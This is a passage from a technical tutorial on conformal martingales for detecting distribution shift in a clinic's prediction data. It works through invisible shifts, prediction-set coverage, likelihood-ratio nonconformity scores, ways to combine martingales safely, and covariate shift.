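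$$\tfrac12\left[0.15 \ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.05} + 0.85 \ln\tfrac{0.85}{0.95}\right] + \tfrac12\left[0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.15} + 0.95 \ln\tfrac{0.95}{0.85}\right] \approx 0.060.$$

At 0.060 nats per patient, evidence of 100 takes about 76 patients.

The clinic may choose its bet after learning a patient's age group, because under exchangeability the p-value is uniform in either group. If the clinic still ranks within groups but uses one betting function for everyone, the excess of small p-values among older patients partly cancels the shortage among younger ones. The best growth rate then falls to 0.018 nats per patient, and the martingale takes about 257 patients to reach 100.

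This assumes that the clinic thought of age in advance. If the errors had moved between smokers and non-smokers, and the two were equally common in each age group, ranking within age groups would have revealed nothing. Dolin and colleagues propose comparing the joint distribution of patients' features and the correctness of their predictions before and after deployment, which can reveal that errors have become concentrated in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance in any of a large family of subgroups. Both approaches look for changes in where errors occur, which the overall error rate cannot show. Ranking within categories also requires categories that don't overlap, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that real subpopulations often overlap.

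### What invisibility implies for prediction sets

Many users of conformal scores want prediction sets rather than tests. A conformal prediction set for an input $x$ contains every label $y$ whose score $A(x, y)$ is at most a threshold $q$. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the true label. For a target coverage of 90%, $q$ is roughly the 90th percentile of the reference scores.

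The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at most $q$. After a shift, coverage is therefore $G_1(q)$, the new distribution function of the scores evaluated at the old threshold, as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) states. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) write that, under any kind of shift, coverage with fixed calibration data depends only on the old and new score distributions. An invisible shift leaves these two distributions equal, so overall coverage stays the same at every target level.

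It follows that a drop in coverage can never be invisible to a martingale that uses the same score. Suppose coverage falls from 90% to 85%. Scores above the threshold then rise from 10% to 15% of the total, and by the data-processing inequality the full score distributions diverge at least as much as these two percentages do:

$$D(g_1 \,\|\, g_0) \ge 0.15 \ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.10} + 0.85 \ln\tfrac{0.85}{0.90} \approx 0.012.$$

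With the ideal bet and a very large reference set, the evidence would reach 100 within about 380 patients. A small change in the score distribution has only a limited effect on coverage, which changes by at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distribution functions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a similar bound for independent scores whose distributions may differ.

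Some shifts that a conformal martingale cannot detect do no harm to predictions. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) simulates 10,000 pairs of inputs and labels with a correlation of 0.5, followed by 10,000 more after a shift. The score is the true conditional density of the label given the input, which is ideal for prediction. When the means moved from $(0,0)$ to $(20,10)$, the points from before and after the shift did not overlap, yet the evidence did not grow. The label had moved by exactly as much as the input predicted, so the prediction intervals kept their coverage and average width. A much smaller move, to $(2,2)$, broke the relation between input and label. The evidence passed $10^{255}$, and the intervals lost their coverage.

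Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that conformal martingales respond only to shifts that disrupt the predictive guarantee. But that guarantee concerns only overall coverage, so a martingale can miss a shift that reduces coverage for one group. In the swapped-error example, suppose the clinic sets a coverage target of 85% and uses the right-or-wrong score. The threshold is then 0, and each prediction set contains just the most probable diagnosis. Overall coverage is 90% before and after the swap, but coverage for older patients falls from 95% to 85%.

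Much larger drops are possible because an invisible shift could concentrate every miss in one group. If the sets miss 10% of all patients, coverage could fall to 80% in a group containing half of the patients, to 60% in a group containing a quarter, or to zero in a group containing a tenth. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) bounds the gap between coverage for patients with given features and overall coverage by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the score distribution for those patients and the overall one. An invisible shift keeps the overall distribution fixed but can change the distribution for those patients.

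Differences of this kind occur in practice even without a shift. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's disease biomarkers in two groups of research participants. Standard conformal methods under-covered the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target, although overall coverage met the intended level. In one group, for example, 90% prediction bands covered only about 83% of visits by patients in the study's highest category of dementia ratings, an estimate based on only 40 visits.

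The prediction sets can also become less useful while their coverage stays the same, because the score distribution includes only the scores of true labels, while a set's size also depends on the scores of wrong labels. Suppose the classifier gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.6 for 80% of patients, 0.3 for 15% and 0.1 for 5%. With a 90% coverage target, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3, and coverage is 95%. For the 80% of patients whose true diagnosis gets 0.6, the other two diagnoses initially get 0.2 each, so the set contains one diagnosis. After the patients' symptoms change, the other two get 0.35 and 0.05. The true diagnosis still gets 0.6, so the martingale cannot detect the shift, but the set now contains two diagnoses for these patients.

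A loss that weighs some errors more heavily than others can also increase. If a wrong diagnosis counts ten times as much for an older patient as for a younger one, the swap in error rates raises the average loss per patient from 0.325 to 0.775, where a wrong diagnosis for a younger patient counts as 1. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes monitoring a chosen loss directly. Its method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the new average loss exceeds an upper confidence bound on the old one by more than a set tolerance. This would detect the increase if the clinic tracked the weighted loss, but not if it tracked the plain error rate, which is still 10%.

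The link to overall coverage also requires the martingale and the prediction sets to use the same score. In the experiment with letters, the score was the classifier's confidence, which did not involve the true label, so low evidence gives no information about coverage in that experiment. The classifier recognizes only digits and cannot label any letter correctly.

### Changes that no exchangeability test can detect

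A different score can reveal any of the shifts above, but no score helps when a change leaves the observations themselves exchangeable, or nearly so.

A shift that is complete before the first observation leaves the score distribution unchanged during the stream. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this case with a two-class classifier. The share of one class was 25% in the training distribution and 75% from the start of the stream, enough to reduce accuracy by more than 10%. In 50 runs, the conformal martingales did not grow. When 100 observations from the old distribution came first, the martingales detected the shift in some runs but missed it in most. The failures in this second experiment reflect the test's design rather than an absolute limit on detection. The reference set filled with new observations as it grew, and the bet was the simple mixture of power bets, which gains only from small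 p-values.

When very few observations precede the change, however, any test's chance of detecting it is limited. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of coin tosses in which only the first coin has a different bias. Suppose the first toss is fair and every later one gives heads with probability 0.9. If the first toss also gave heads with probability 0.9, the sequence would be exchangeable. The two cases differ only in the first toss, so any sequence of results is at most $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times as probable in the first case as in the second. A test with a false-alarm probability of at most 1% therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting the change, however many tosses follow. With two fair tosses at the start, the limit is 25%.

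Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a general version of this result for a change after any fixed number of observations. For any test, there are changes that it detects with a probability at most slightly above its false-alarm level. Even for one particular change, the probability of detection stays below 1 if the new distribution produces only observations that the old one could also have produced. A longer stream adds data only from the new distribution, so the remedy is to put more data from the old distribution at the start.

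Frequent changes can also be undetectable. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin to decide which of two laboratories receives each patient's sample, and one laboratory makes many more mistakes than the other. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of observations from the two laboratories, each observation is an independent draw from the same mixture, $\tfrac12 P_A + \tfrac12 P_B$, even though the laboratory changes often. The stream is therefore IID, and so exchangeable.

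The clinic's stream is the simplest of the mixtures of IID streams that de Finetti's theorem describes, because it has only one distribution. If a single coin toss at the start instead decided which laboratory would handle every sample, the stream would be a mixture of two IID streams. Ramdas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two coins that show heads 30% and 70% of the time. Choosing a coin afresh for each toss gives about 50% heads in the long run, while choosing one coin for the whole sequence gives about 30% or about 70%. Both sequences are exchangeable, so a test of exchangeability cannot distinguish either from an ordinary IID stream.

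The stream stays exchangeable if the clinic also records which laboratory produced each result, because the pairs of laboratory and result are IID too. The clinic can then compare the two laboratories directly, but that is a different test. Order matters only if the choice of laboratory follows a pattern in time, for example if each laboratory handles all samples for a week, or if the share sent to the worse one increases partway through the stream.

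### Retraining the score

The proof that these shifts are undetectable assumes a fixed score. But the online conformal martingale retrains its model as data arrive, and a shift that leaves the distribution of the original score unchanged may change the distribution of a later one.

Suppose the clinic's blood-pressure errors, in standard units, follow N(0,1) before a change. Afterwards, every patient's pressure is below the prediction, but the sizes of the errors have the same distribution as before. The absolute residual therefore can't reveal the change. Now suppose the model corrects for its average error over the whole stream. By the time half of the training data are new, it has lowered its predictions by about 0.4. The online version recomputes all scores with the latest model, so the root-mean-square residual is now about 1.08 for the old patients and 0.72 for the new ones. The order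 of the scores matters again, but a bet on small p-values would lose because the new patients' residuals tend to be smaller.

By that time, however, new patients also make up half of the reference set, which may have removed much of the comparison's power.

Retraining the model may not reveal the shift either. In the example with reflected errors, the errors average zero before and after the change. A model that minimizes squared error estimates the average, so retraining barely changes its predictions, and the absolute residuals remain as uninformative as before. Hallberg Szabadváry describes the set of invisible shifts as a "moving target" when the score changes with the data, but the earlier *Conformal Blindness* calls it speculative that such scores are more robust.

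The clinic must also retrain in a way that keeps the false-alarm bound. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an extreme example of a score that breaks it, which is 0 for every value that has already occurred in the stream and 1 for any other. With continuous data, the newest observation always has the highest score, so the $n$th p-value is never above $1/n$, even if nothing has changed. The online version keeps the bound by training on the newest observation in the same way as all the others. However, this lets the model adapt to an unusual observation before scoring it, which can make that observation look less unusual.

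## Choosing a nonconformity score for an expected shift

Suppose a new strain of flu is spreading in a neighbouring country, and doctors there have published measurements from several hundred patients. The clinic has a good idea of how its data will change when the strain arrives, so it can choose a score suited to that change. In theory the best choice is the likelihood ratio. Most standard scores are also likelihood ratios, each for a different simple shift, which helps explain what they detect and what they miss.

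### The likelihood ratio

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of an observation before and after the expected shift. The likelihood ratio

$$L(z) = \frac{p_1(z)}{p_0(z)}$$

is large for observations that are much more common after the shift than before it. As shown earlier, a score reaches the upper bound on the growth rate, $D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)$, exactly when it determines $L$, so $L$ itself reaches it. So does any strictly increasing function of $L$, such as its logarithm, because it ranks the observations in the same order and therefore gives the same p-values.

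Other scores also reach the bound, including the interleaved digits described earlier, but the likelihood ratio makes betting much easier. By definition, the new density is $L$ times the old one, so the density of the p-values at $u$ is the value of $L$ that a fraction $u$ of the old observations exceed. This value falls as $u$ rises, so the ideal bet decreases with the p-value, and even simple bets can approximate it.

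Suppose the clinic records each patient's temperature $x$ and heart rate $h$ in standard units, and that among its usual patients these are independent draws from N(0,1). The new strain raises the average temperature by 1 and the average heart rate by 0.5. Then

$$\log L(x, h) = x + \tfrac12 h - \tfrac58,$$

so the clinic can use $x + h/2$ as its score. The best growth rate is 0.625 nats per patient, and the evidence reaches 100 after about 7 patients. With temperature alone it would take about 9 patients, and with heart rate alone about 37.

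The likelihood ratio remains the best score when new patients contaminate a growing reference set. If a fraction $c$ of the reference set is old, its density is $c\,p_0 + (1-c)\,p_1$, and the ratio of the new density to this mixture is

$$\frac{L}{c + (1-c)L}.$$

This is still a strictly increasing function of $L$, so the best ranking does not change, although the growth rate falls.

For labelled data, the ratio splits into two factors:

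$$L(x, y) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} \cdot \frac{p_1(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

In a covariate shift, the factor on the right equals 1, so the best score depends only on the input. In a concept shift with an unchanged input distribution, only the factor on the right remains. Factoring the other way shows that the best score for a label shift depends only on the label. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025) derives the optimal score for several such cases.

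The likelihood ratio also gives a single new observation, ranked among old ones, the lowest average p-value of any score. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves this as a conformal version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that, among tests with the same probability of a false alarm, one that rejects when the likelihood ratio is large is most likely to detect the alternative. In the earlier example where only temperature rose, a new patient's average p-value is 0.24 with temperature as the score, 0.36 with the distance from the old average, and 0.5 with height.

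### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The clinic will rarely know the two densities, but it can estimate their ratio from examples. It labels its own past patients 0 and the published patients 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If a fraction $\pi$ of the training examples have the label 1, the ideal classifier outputs

$$c(z) = \frac{\pi\, p_1(z)}{\pi\, p_1(z) + (1-\pi)\, p_0(z)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L(z) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{c(z)}{1 - c(z)}.$$

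With 900 old patients and 100 new ones, for example, an output of 0.3 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $9 \times 0.3/0.7 \approx 3.9$. The raw output is an equally good score because $c$ increases with $L$, so the clinic does not need to make this conversion. The training set's proportions and the accuracy of the probabilities don't matter as long as the order is right. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) makes the same point about pre-trained scores that approximate the ratio.

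Errors in how a score orders the observations do reduce the evidence. In the example with temperature and heart rate, any weighted sum of the two is a possible score. If its weight vector is at an angle $\varphi$ to the best one, the growth rate is $\cos^2\varphi$ times the maximum. The plain sum $x + h$ is off by about 18 degrees, so its growth rate is 90% of the maximum.

The loss can be much larger when there are many measurements. Suppose the clinic records 100 independent measurements, and the new strain raises one of them by one standard deviation. The clinic doesn't know which one, so it weights each measurement by the published patients' average minus its own patients' average. With 100 published patients, the random errors in the 100 weights are together about as large as the one real difference, and the growth rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.25 nats. With 1,000 published patients,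 it is about 0.45 nats.

A badly trained classifier doesn't cause false alarms, provided the clinic keeps the training data out of the test. Classifiers often fit their training examples too closely, so if the clinic also used those past patients as the reference set, they would tend to get lower scores than new patients of the same kind, and the new patients would look unusual even without a shift. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* gives the general condition that the observations to be ranked must remain exchangeable given everything used to build the score. Vovk and colleagues therefore allow the score to depend on data from before the stream.

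For a dataset of fixed length, Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, suggest learning the score from, for example, the odd-numbered observations and testing the even-numbered ones. In a live stream, the clinic could retrain its classifier every few months and rank patients only against others who arrived after the latest retraining. But each retraining would empty the reference set, so the clinic could not detect a change that was complete by then.

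An estimated likelihood ratio can work nearly as well as the exact one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use conformal p-values to compute a range that contains the true changepoint with a chosen probability. They simulated 100 observations whose distribution changed from N(−1,1) to N(1,1) after the 40th. Over 1,000 runs, the 95% ranges covered 31.4 positions on average with the exact ratio and 33.6 with a ratio estimated from the same 100 observations. For images, they take an existing classifier and divide its probability for the class that is most common before a candidate changepoint by its probability for the class that is most common after it. This estimates the reciprocal of $L$, which reverses the ranking but keeps the same information. But their method analyzes a complete dataset, so it can use all the later observations to score an early one, which the clinic cannot do while the data are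 still arriving.

### Standard scores as likelihood ratios

Without examples of the shift, the clinic has to use a general-purpose score. In doing so, it implicitly assumes a particular shift, which we can identify by working out which shift would make the score a likelihood ratio.

Take the residual $r = y - \hat y$ and suppose that prediction errors follow N(0,1). If all outcomes rise by $\delta$, then $\log L = \delta r - \delta^2/2$, which increases with $r$, so the signed residual is the best score. If the standard deviation of the errors instead grows from 1 to $\sigma$, then

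$$\log L = \frac{r^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) - \log \sigma,$$

which increases with $|r|$, so the absolute residual is the best score.

Suppose a classifier's probabilities are correct under the old distribution, and diagnoses then become random, so that each of the $K$ labels has probability $1/K$ whatever the symptoms. The likelihood ratio $L$ is then $1/(K\,p_0(y \mid x))$, which gives patients the same ranking as 1 minus the classifier's probability for the true label. If new observations are instead spread evenly over some region, $p_1$ is constant there and $L$ is proportional to $1/p_0$, so the best score rises as the density under the old distribution falls. Distance to the nearest training observations is a rough substitute, since it is large where old observations are sparse.

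In the table, $z_{(j)}$ is the $j$th nearest training observation and $\hat p_0$ is an estimated density or probability. The representation $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that an inner layer of a neural network computes from the input $x$, and $\bar\phi$ is its average over the training data.

| Score | Formula | A shift it detects | A shift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\frac1k \sum_{j=1}^k \lVert z - z_{(j)} \rVert$ | Patients appear in a region that had none | Two equally dense groups of patients change their shares |
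| Density estimate | $-\log \hat p_0(z)$ | Measurements spread out over the whole range | Equally rare high temperatures replace the low ones |
| Absolute residual | $\lvert y - \hat y \rvert$ | Errors grow in both directions | Every error changes sign |
| Signed residual | $y - \hat y$ | All outcomes rise by the same amount | Two equally large groups, one predicted too high and one too low, swap their errors |
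| 1 minus the probability of the true label | $1 - \hat p_0(y \mid x)$ | Diagnoses become random | Flu becomes more common, and the classifier is equally sure of every diagnosis |
| Distance in a representation | $\lVert \phi(x) - \bar\phi \rVert$ | Representations spread out in all directions | The change affects only features that the representation discards |

The choice between the two residuals depends partly on the bet. If all blood pressures rise by one standard deviation of the errors, the best bet gains an average of 0.5 nats per patient with the signed residual and only 0.16 with the absolute residual, as in the temperature example. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, the best bet gains the full 0.81 nats with either residual, because the likelihood ratio depends only on $|r|$. But the extra p-values fall near 0 with the absolute residual and near both 0 and 1 with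 the signed one. The bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 for a p-value below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise therefore gains an average of 0.12 nats per patient with the absolute residual and loses 0.14 with the signed one.

Distance-based scores depend on the units of measurement. If heart rate typically varies by 10 beats per minute and temperature by half a degree, a nearest-neighbour score in these units depends almost entirely on heart rate. Standardizing the measurements solves this, but distance-based scores also detect a shift more slowly when most of the measurements are irrelevant to it. In the example where one of 100 measurements rises by one standard deviation, the distance from the old average allows a growth rate of only about 0.0025 nats per patient. The evidence would take about 1,800 patients to reach 100, compared with about 18 for the score that the clinic learned from 100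 published patients.

A good representation can reduce this problem by keeping only the relevant features of an image or a sensor reading, but which features are relevant depends on the task. A network trained to diagnose flu, for example, may discard a patient's height. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) even trains a representation to keep a shift detector, such as a conformal martingale, from raising an alarm, in order to find features that stay stable when conditions change. Such features may be useful for prediction, but a clinic that used them to monitor its patients could miss the changes it was looking for.

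### Simulated detection delays

Volkhonskiy and colleagues compared two of these scores in the simulations mentioned earlier, where the mean of normal data with variance 1 rose from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2 at the 100th or 200th observation. Both scores used 200 training observations from before the change. For the likelihood ratio, the authors treated the new mean as a draw from N(1,1), which gives

$$\alpha(z) = \frac{N(z;\, 1, 2)}{N(z;\, \hat\mu_0, 1)},$$

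where $N(z;\, \mu, v)$ is the normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and $\hat\mu_0$ is the average of the training observations. If $\hat\mu_0 = 0$, this score is lowest at $z = -1$ and rises in both directions, so −3 counts as just as unusual as 1. The exact ratio for a rise in the mean would always increase with $z$. After a rise to 1, however, few observations fall below −1, so with a very large reference set the approximation still allows about 0.47 of the possible 0.5 nats.

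The main baseline was CUSUM, a classical method that looks for the starting point after which the data fit the new distribution best relative to the old one. One version was given both distributions exactly. Another, called an oracle in the paper, was given only that the data were normal with variance 1, and treated each mean as a draw from N(0,1). The table gives average delays at a 5% probability of a false alarm. Both conformal methods use the bet that multiplies the capital by 1.5 or 0.5.

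| New mean | Change at | Likelihood-ratio score | Nearest-neighbour score | CUSUM, means unknown | CUSUM, distributions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 14.0 | 33.5 | 61.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 200 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

When Volkhonskiy and colleagues allowed a 10% probability of a false alarm, the delays in the top row fell to 8.9, 17.7, 43.5 and 4.0.

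The choice of score mattered most for the smallest shift, as we would expect if the nearest-neighbour score behaves much like the distance from the old mean. That distance achieves about a third of the highest possible growth rate when the new mean is 1, and about two thirds when it is 2, because nearly all the extreme values are then on the same side of the old mean.

The comparison with the oracle is slightly unfair because the likelihood-ratio score used a good guess of the new mean, while the oracle treated rises and falls as equally likely. But the nearest-neighbour score used no such guess and still detected the shift faster than the oracle in every row.

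The 5% in these experiments is a simulation estimate of how often an alarm came before the change. Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee this rate, because resetting negative log evidence to zero removes the theoretical guarantee. The delays therefore hold for normal data and for streams of about this length. A clinic that wants a 1% bound over many years would have to wait longer for an alarm.

### What the optimality theorems assume

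Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) prove in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction* that conformal martingales can be optimal, but their main theorem is about how to bet on the p-values, not which nonconformity score to use. Let $f_n$ be the density of the $n$th p-value, given the earlier ones, under a particular alternative. The martingale that bets $f_n$ at each step has at least as high an expected log evidence as any other martingale computed from the same p-values. This holds for any stopping rule that depends only on the p-values.

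The theorem assumes that the bettor knows every $f_n$ and that the alternative allows every ordering of the data. It also assumes that the score is one-to-one, meaning that, for a given unordered set of data, no two different observations get the same score. This condition excludes some of the best scores, such as the clinic's $x + h/2$, which gives a patient with $x = 1$ and $h = 0$ the same score as one with $x = 0$ and $h = 2$. It also allows the impractical interleaved digits, so the theorem is little help in choosing a score.

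Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz also prove that even martingales that use the full data cannot do better if the p-values are independent of the unordered set of observations. An ordinary change in distribution violates this condition. Suppose one patient arrives before the average temperature rises by 1 and another arrives after it. If their temperatures are 0 and 0.1, the warmer patient came second with probability 52%. If they are −2 and 3, the probability is 99%, so the order, and with it the p-values, depends on which temperatures were observed. When testing exchangeability, this broader result would mean little anyway, because the only martingales that use the full data are constant.

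The two pairs of temperatures also show what ranking discards. In both cases the p-value records only which patient was warmer. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give the best single bet for a case where the bettor may use the likelihood ratios themselves. If only the last of $n+1$ observations is new, the bet multiplies the evidence by

$$\frac{L(z_{n+1})}{\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L(z_i)}.$$

Suppose four earlier patients have temperatures of −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. A fifth patient with a temperature of 2 multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and one with a temperature of 3 multiplies it by 3.9. A conformal p-value doesn't distinguish between these two temperatures, because either would be the highest of the five.

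### When the shift is unknown

A score designed for one shift can be useless against another of the same size. Suppose the clinic uses the score $x + h/2$ and the ideal bet for the expected strain, but a different strain arrives.

| Change in average temperature and heart rate | Best rate with any score | Best rate with $x + h/2$ | Rate with the bet for the expected strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +0.5 (expected) | 0.625 | 0.625 | +0.625 |
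| 0 and +1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.125 |
| −0.5 and +1 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 |

If only heart rate rises, the score still carries some information, but the bet is too aggressive to profit from it. In the last row, the fall in temperature exactly cancels half the rise in heart rate, so no bet on this score can detect the shift. A general-purpose score, such as the distance of $(x, h)$ from the usual average, would have been safer because it allows 0.14 nats per patient for a shift of the expected size in any direction.

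The clinic can also run several martingales with different scores. If it splits its capital equally among $K$ of them, the evidence is their average, which is never less than $1/K$ times the highest:

$$\ln\!\left(\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K S^{(k)}\right) \ge \max_k\, \ln S^{(k)} - \ln K.$$

Splitting the capital equally among three scores loses at most 1.1 nats compared with the best of them, or about two patients' worth of growth at the rates above. With ten scores, the loss is at most 2.3 nats. If the score for the expected strain instead gets half the capital, the loss relative to that score is at most 0.69 nats, however many others share the rest.

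Averaging different bets on the same p-values is always valid, but averaging martingales built from different scores may not be, because each score produces its own p-values. Each martingale is a fair game for a bettor who knows the earlier p-values for its own score. For the average to be a martingale, each game must also be fair to a bettor who knows the earlier p-values for all the scores.

Conformal martingales generally fail this condition. Suppose that temperatures are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around 0, and that the clinic uses both $x$ and $|x|$ as scores. Suppose also that the p-values show that the second patient was warmer than the first but closer to 0. The first patient's temperature must then be below 0, and so must the average of the two. The third patient is therefore warmer than both with probability 1/2, between them with probability 1/3,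 and colder than both with probability 1/6. Someone who saw only the ranks of $x$ would give each case a probability of 1/3, so a bettor who sees both sets of p-values can profit even though the distribution hasn't changed.

Choe and Ramdas (2024) demonstrate a similar failure in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. (A filtration is the information available at each time.) They generated independent zeros and ones, with ones 30% of the time, and stopped a conformal martingale as soon as the data contained five zeros in a row. If this stopping rule were safe, the martingale's average value when stopped would be 1, but over 10,000 runs it was 1.39. The rule used the data, which contain more information than the p-values. Ramdas and colleagues had already noted that only stopping rules based on the p-values are safe for these martingales. Averaging the martingale over several rounds of random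 tie-breaking is also not safe in general, because each round produces its own p-values.

None of this affects the false-alarm bound for a single martingale, because Ville's inequality covers every moment of the stream. The clinic can therefore combine scores safely by running $K$ martingales and raising an alarm when any one of them reaches $100K$. Under exchangeability, each reaches that level with probability at most $1/(100K)$, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however the scores depend on one another. Compared with using the best score alone, its martingale must again grow by an extra $\ln K$ nats. A valid average would raise the alarm sooner only when several scores respond to the same shift. With three scores, for example, two martingales at 150 would be enough to bring the average to 100.

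Choe and Ramdas propose a more general solution, called an adjuster, which replaces the evidence with a reduced function of its highest value so far. One adjuster turns a highest value of $m$ into

$$\frac{m - 1 - \ln m}{(\ln m)^2},$$

so 10,000 becomes about 118. The adjusted values remain valid whatever information decides when to stop, and the clinic may average them. This flexibility has a price. For the average of three adjusted martingales to reach 100 through one of them alone, that martingale must reach about 32,000 instead of 300, which takes another 4.7 nats. Choe and Ramdas prove that some adjustment of this kind is necessary if the method has to work for every such process. It seems worthwhile mainly when the clinic may end the test for reasons unrelated to the alarm level, such as something a doctor notices in the records.

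The clinic must not run many martingales and report only the highest as if it had been the only one. With 20 scores and an alarm level of 100, the probability that at least one martingale raises a false alarm can be as high as 20%. If the martingales were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would be about 18%. The clinic can compare scores on last year's data if it then fixes its choice and starts again with evidence of 1 and a new reference set.

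## Covariate shift

If a new retirement home brings a clinic more older patients, the clinic's data undergo a covariate shift. A conformal martingale built on a score that uses the label, such as a prediction error, can detect this shift only if the score's distribution differs between older and younger patients. Such a martingale can therefore miss a very large covariate shift or raise an alarm over a harmless one.

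### The score distribution as an average over inputs

Let $G(t \mid x)$ be the probability that a patient with input $x$ has a score of at most $t$. The score is a fixed function of the input and the label, and a covariate shift does not change the distribution of labels given inputs, so $G(t \mid x)$ stays the same. The overall score distribution is the average of $G(t \mid x)$ over the patients, and the shift changes only the mix of patients in that average. If $w(x)$ is the new density of inputs divided by the old one, then

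$$G_0(t) = \mathbb{E}_0[G(t \mid X)], \qquad G_1(t) = \mathbb{E}_0[w(X)\, G(t \mid X)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over the old patients. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, builds a theory of reweighted scores on this identity. Because $w$ averages 1 over the old patients, the difference is a covariance:

$$G_1(t) - G_0(t) = \mathrm{Cov}_0\big(w(X),\, G(t \mid X)\big).$$

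With independent observations, a covariate shift is visible exactly when this covariance is nonzero for some $t$. If every input has the same score distribution, the covariance is always zero and no covariate shift is visible. Even if score distributions differ between inputs, some shifts can be invisible. For example, if infants' scores had the same distribution as older patients' scores, the clinic could not detect that older patients had replaced infants.

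### Residuals

Suppose the clinic predicts blood pressure, its score is the absolute residual, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. If the model predicts the correct average for every patient, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg at every age, the residuals have the same distribution for everyone. The martingale then cannot detect the shift, even if the share of older patients rises to 100%.

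Now suppose the standard deviation is 5 mmHg for younger patients and 10 mmHg for older ones. Large residuals become more common after the shift. With the ideal bet and a very large reference set, the growth rate is 0.067 nats per patient, so the evidence reaches 100 after about 69 patients. A score that recorded only the age group would need about 12 patients.

The martingale can also detect the shift when the model is biased for some patients. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg at every age, but the model predicts 5 mmHg too low for older patients, the growth rate is 0.024 nats and the evidence takes about 193 patients to reach 100. But if the model also predicts 5 mmHg too high for younger patients, absolute residuals have the same distribution in both groups, so a martingale using this score cannot detect the shift, even though the average error $y - \hat y$ moves from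 −3 to +1 mmHg.

Many regression methods divide each residual by an estimate of its noise scale $\sigma(x)$, giving the score $|y - \hat y|/\sigma(x)$. In the example with unequal noise, the correct scale is 5 mmHg for younger patients and 10 mmHg for older ones. Dividing by these scales gives the residuals the same distribution at every age, so the martingale again can't detect the shift. If the clinic estimated 7 mmHg for older patients instead of 10, their scaled residuals would be about 1.4 times too large, and the martingale could detect the shift, though less clearly than without scaling.

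The choice of score also determines whether coverage falls after the shift. With unscaled residuals, an interval of ±10 mmHg covers 90% of patients before the shift and 79% afterwards. With correctly scaled residuals, the intervals are about ±8 mmHg for younger patients and ±16 mmHg for older ones, and coverage stays at 90% in both groups. The martingale can't detect the shift from the scaled scores, but the intervals don't need correcting.

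### Classifier confidence

The same reasoning applies when the score is 1 minus the classifier's probability for the true diagnosis. Suppose the probabilities are correct and every patient gets 0.8 for one diagnosis, which may vary from patient to patient, and 0.1 for each of the other two. Every patient's score is then 0.2 with probability 80% and 0.9 with probability 20%, so no covariate shift is visible in the scores.

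If the classifier instead gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for younger patients and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for older ones, the possible scores are 0.1 and 0.95 for the young and 0.4 and 0.8 for the old. Each score occurs in only one age group, so the growth rate reaches the full 0.38 nats per patient, and the evidence reaches 100 after about 12 patients. The classifier's probabilities are as correct as before, but its accuracy falls from 84% to 72% because older patients are harder to diagnose.

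A different score hides this shift, much as scaling does in regression. To compute this score, the clinic adds up the probabilities of the diagnoses ranked above the true one, then adds a random fraction of the true diagnosis's own probability. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every patient, regardless of age.

### When an alarm is useful

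An alarm can be a useful early warning even if the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. In the examples above, the intervals lost 11 points of coverage and the classifier lost 12 points of accuracy. A new group of patients may also have problems that no one could have found in the old data, and the clinic may want a doctor to look at them.

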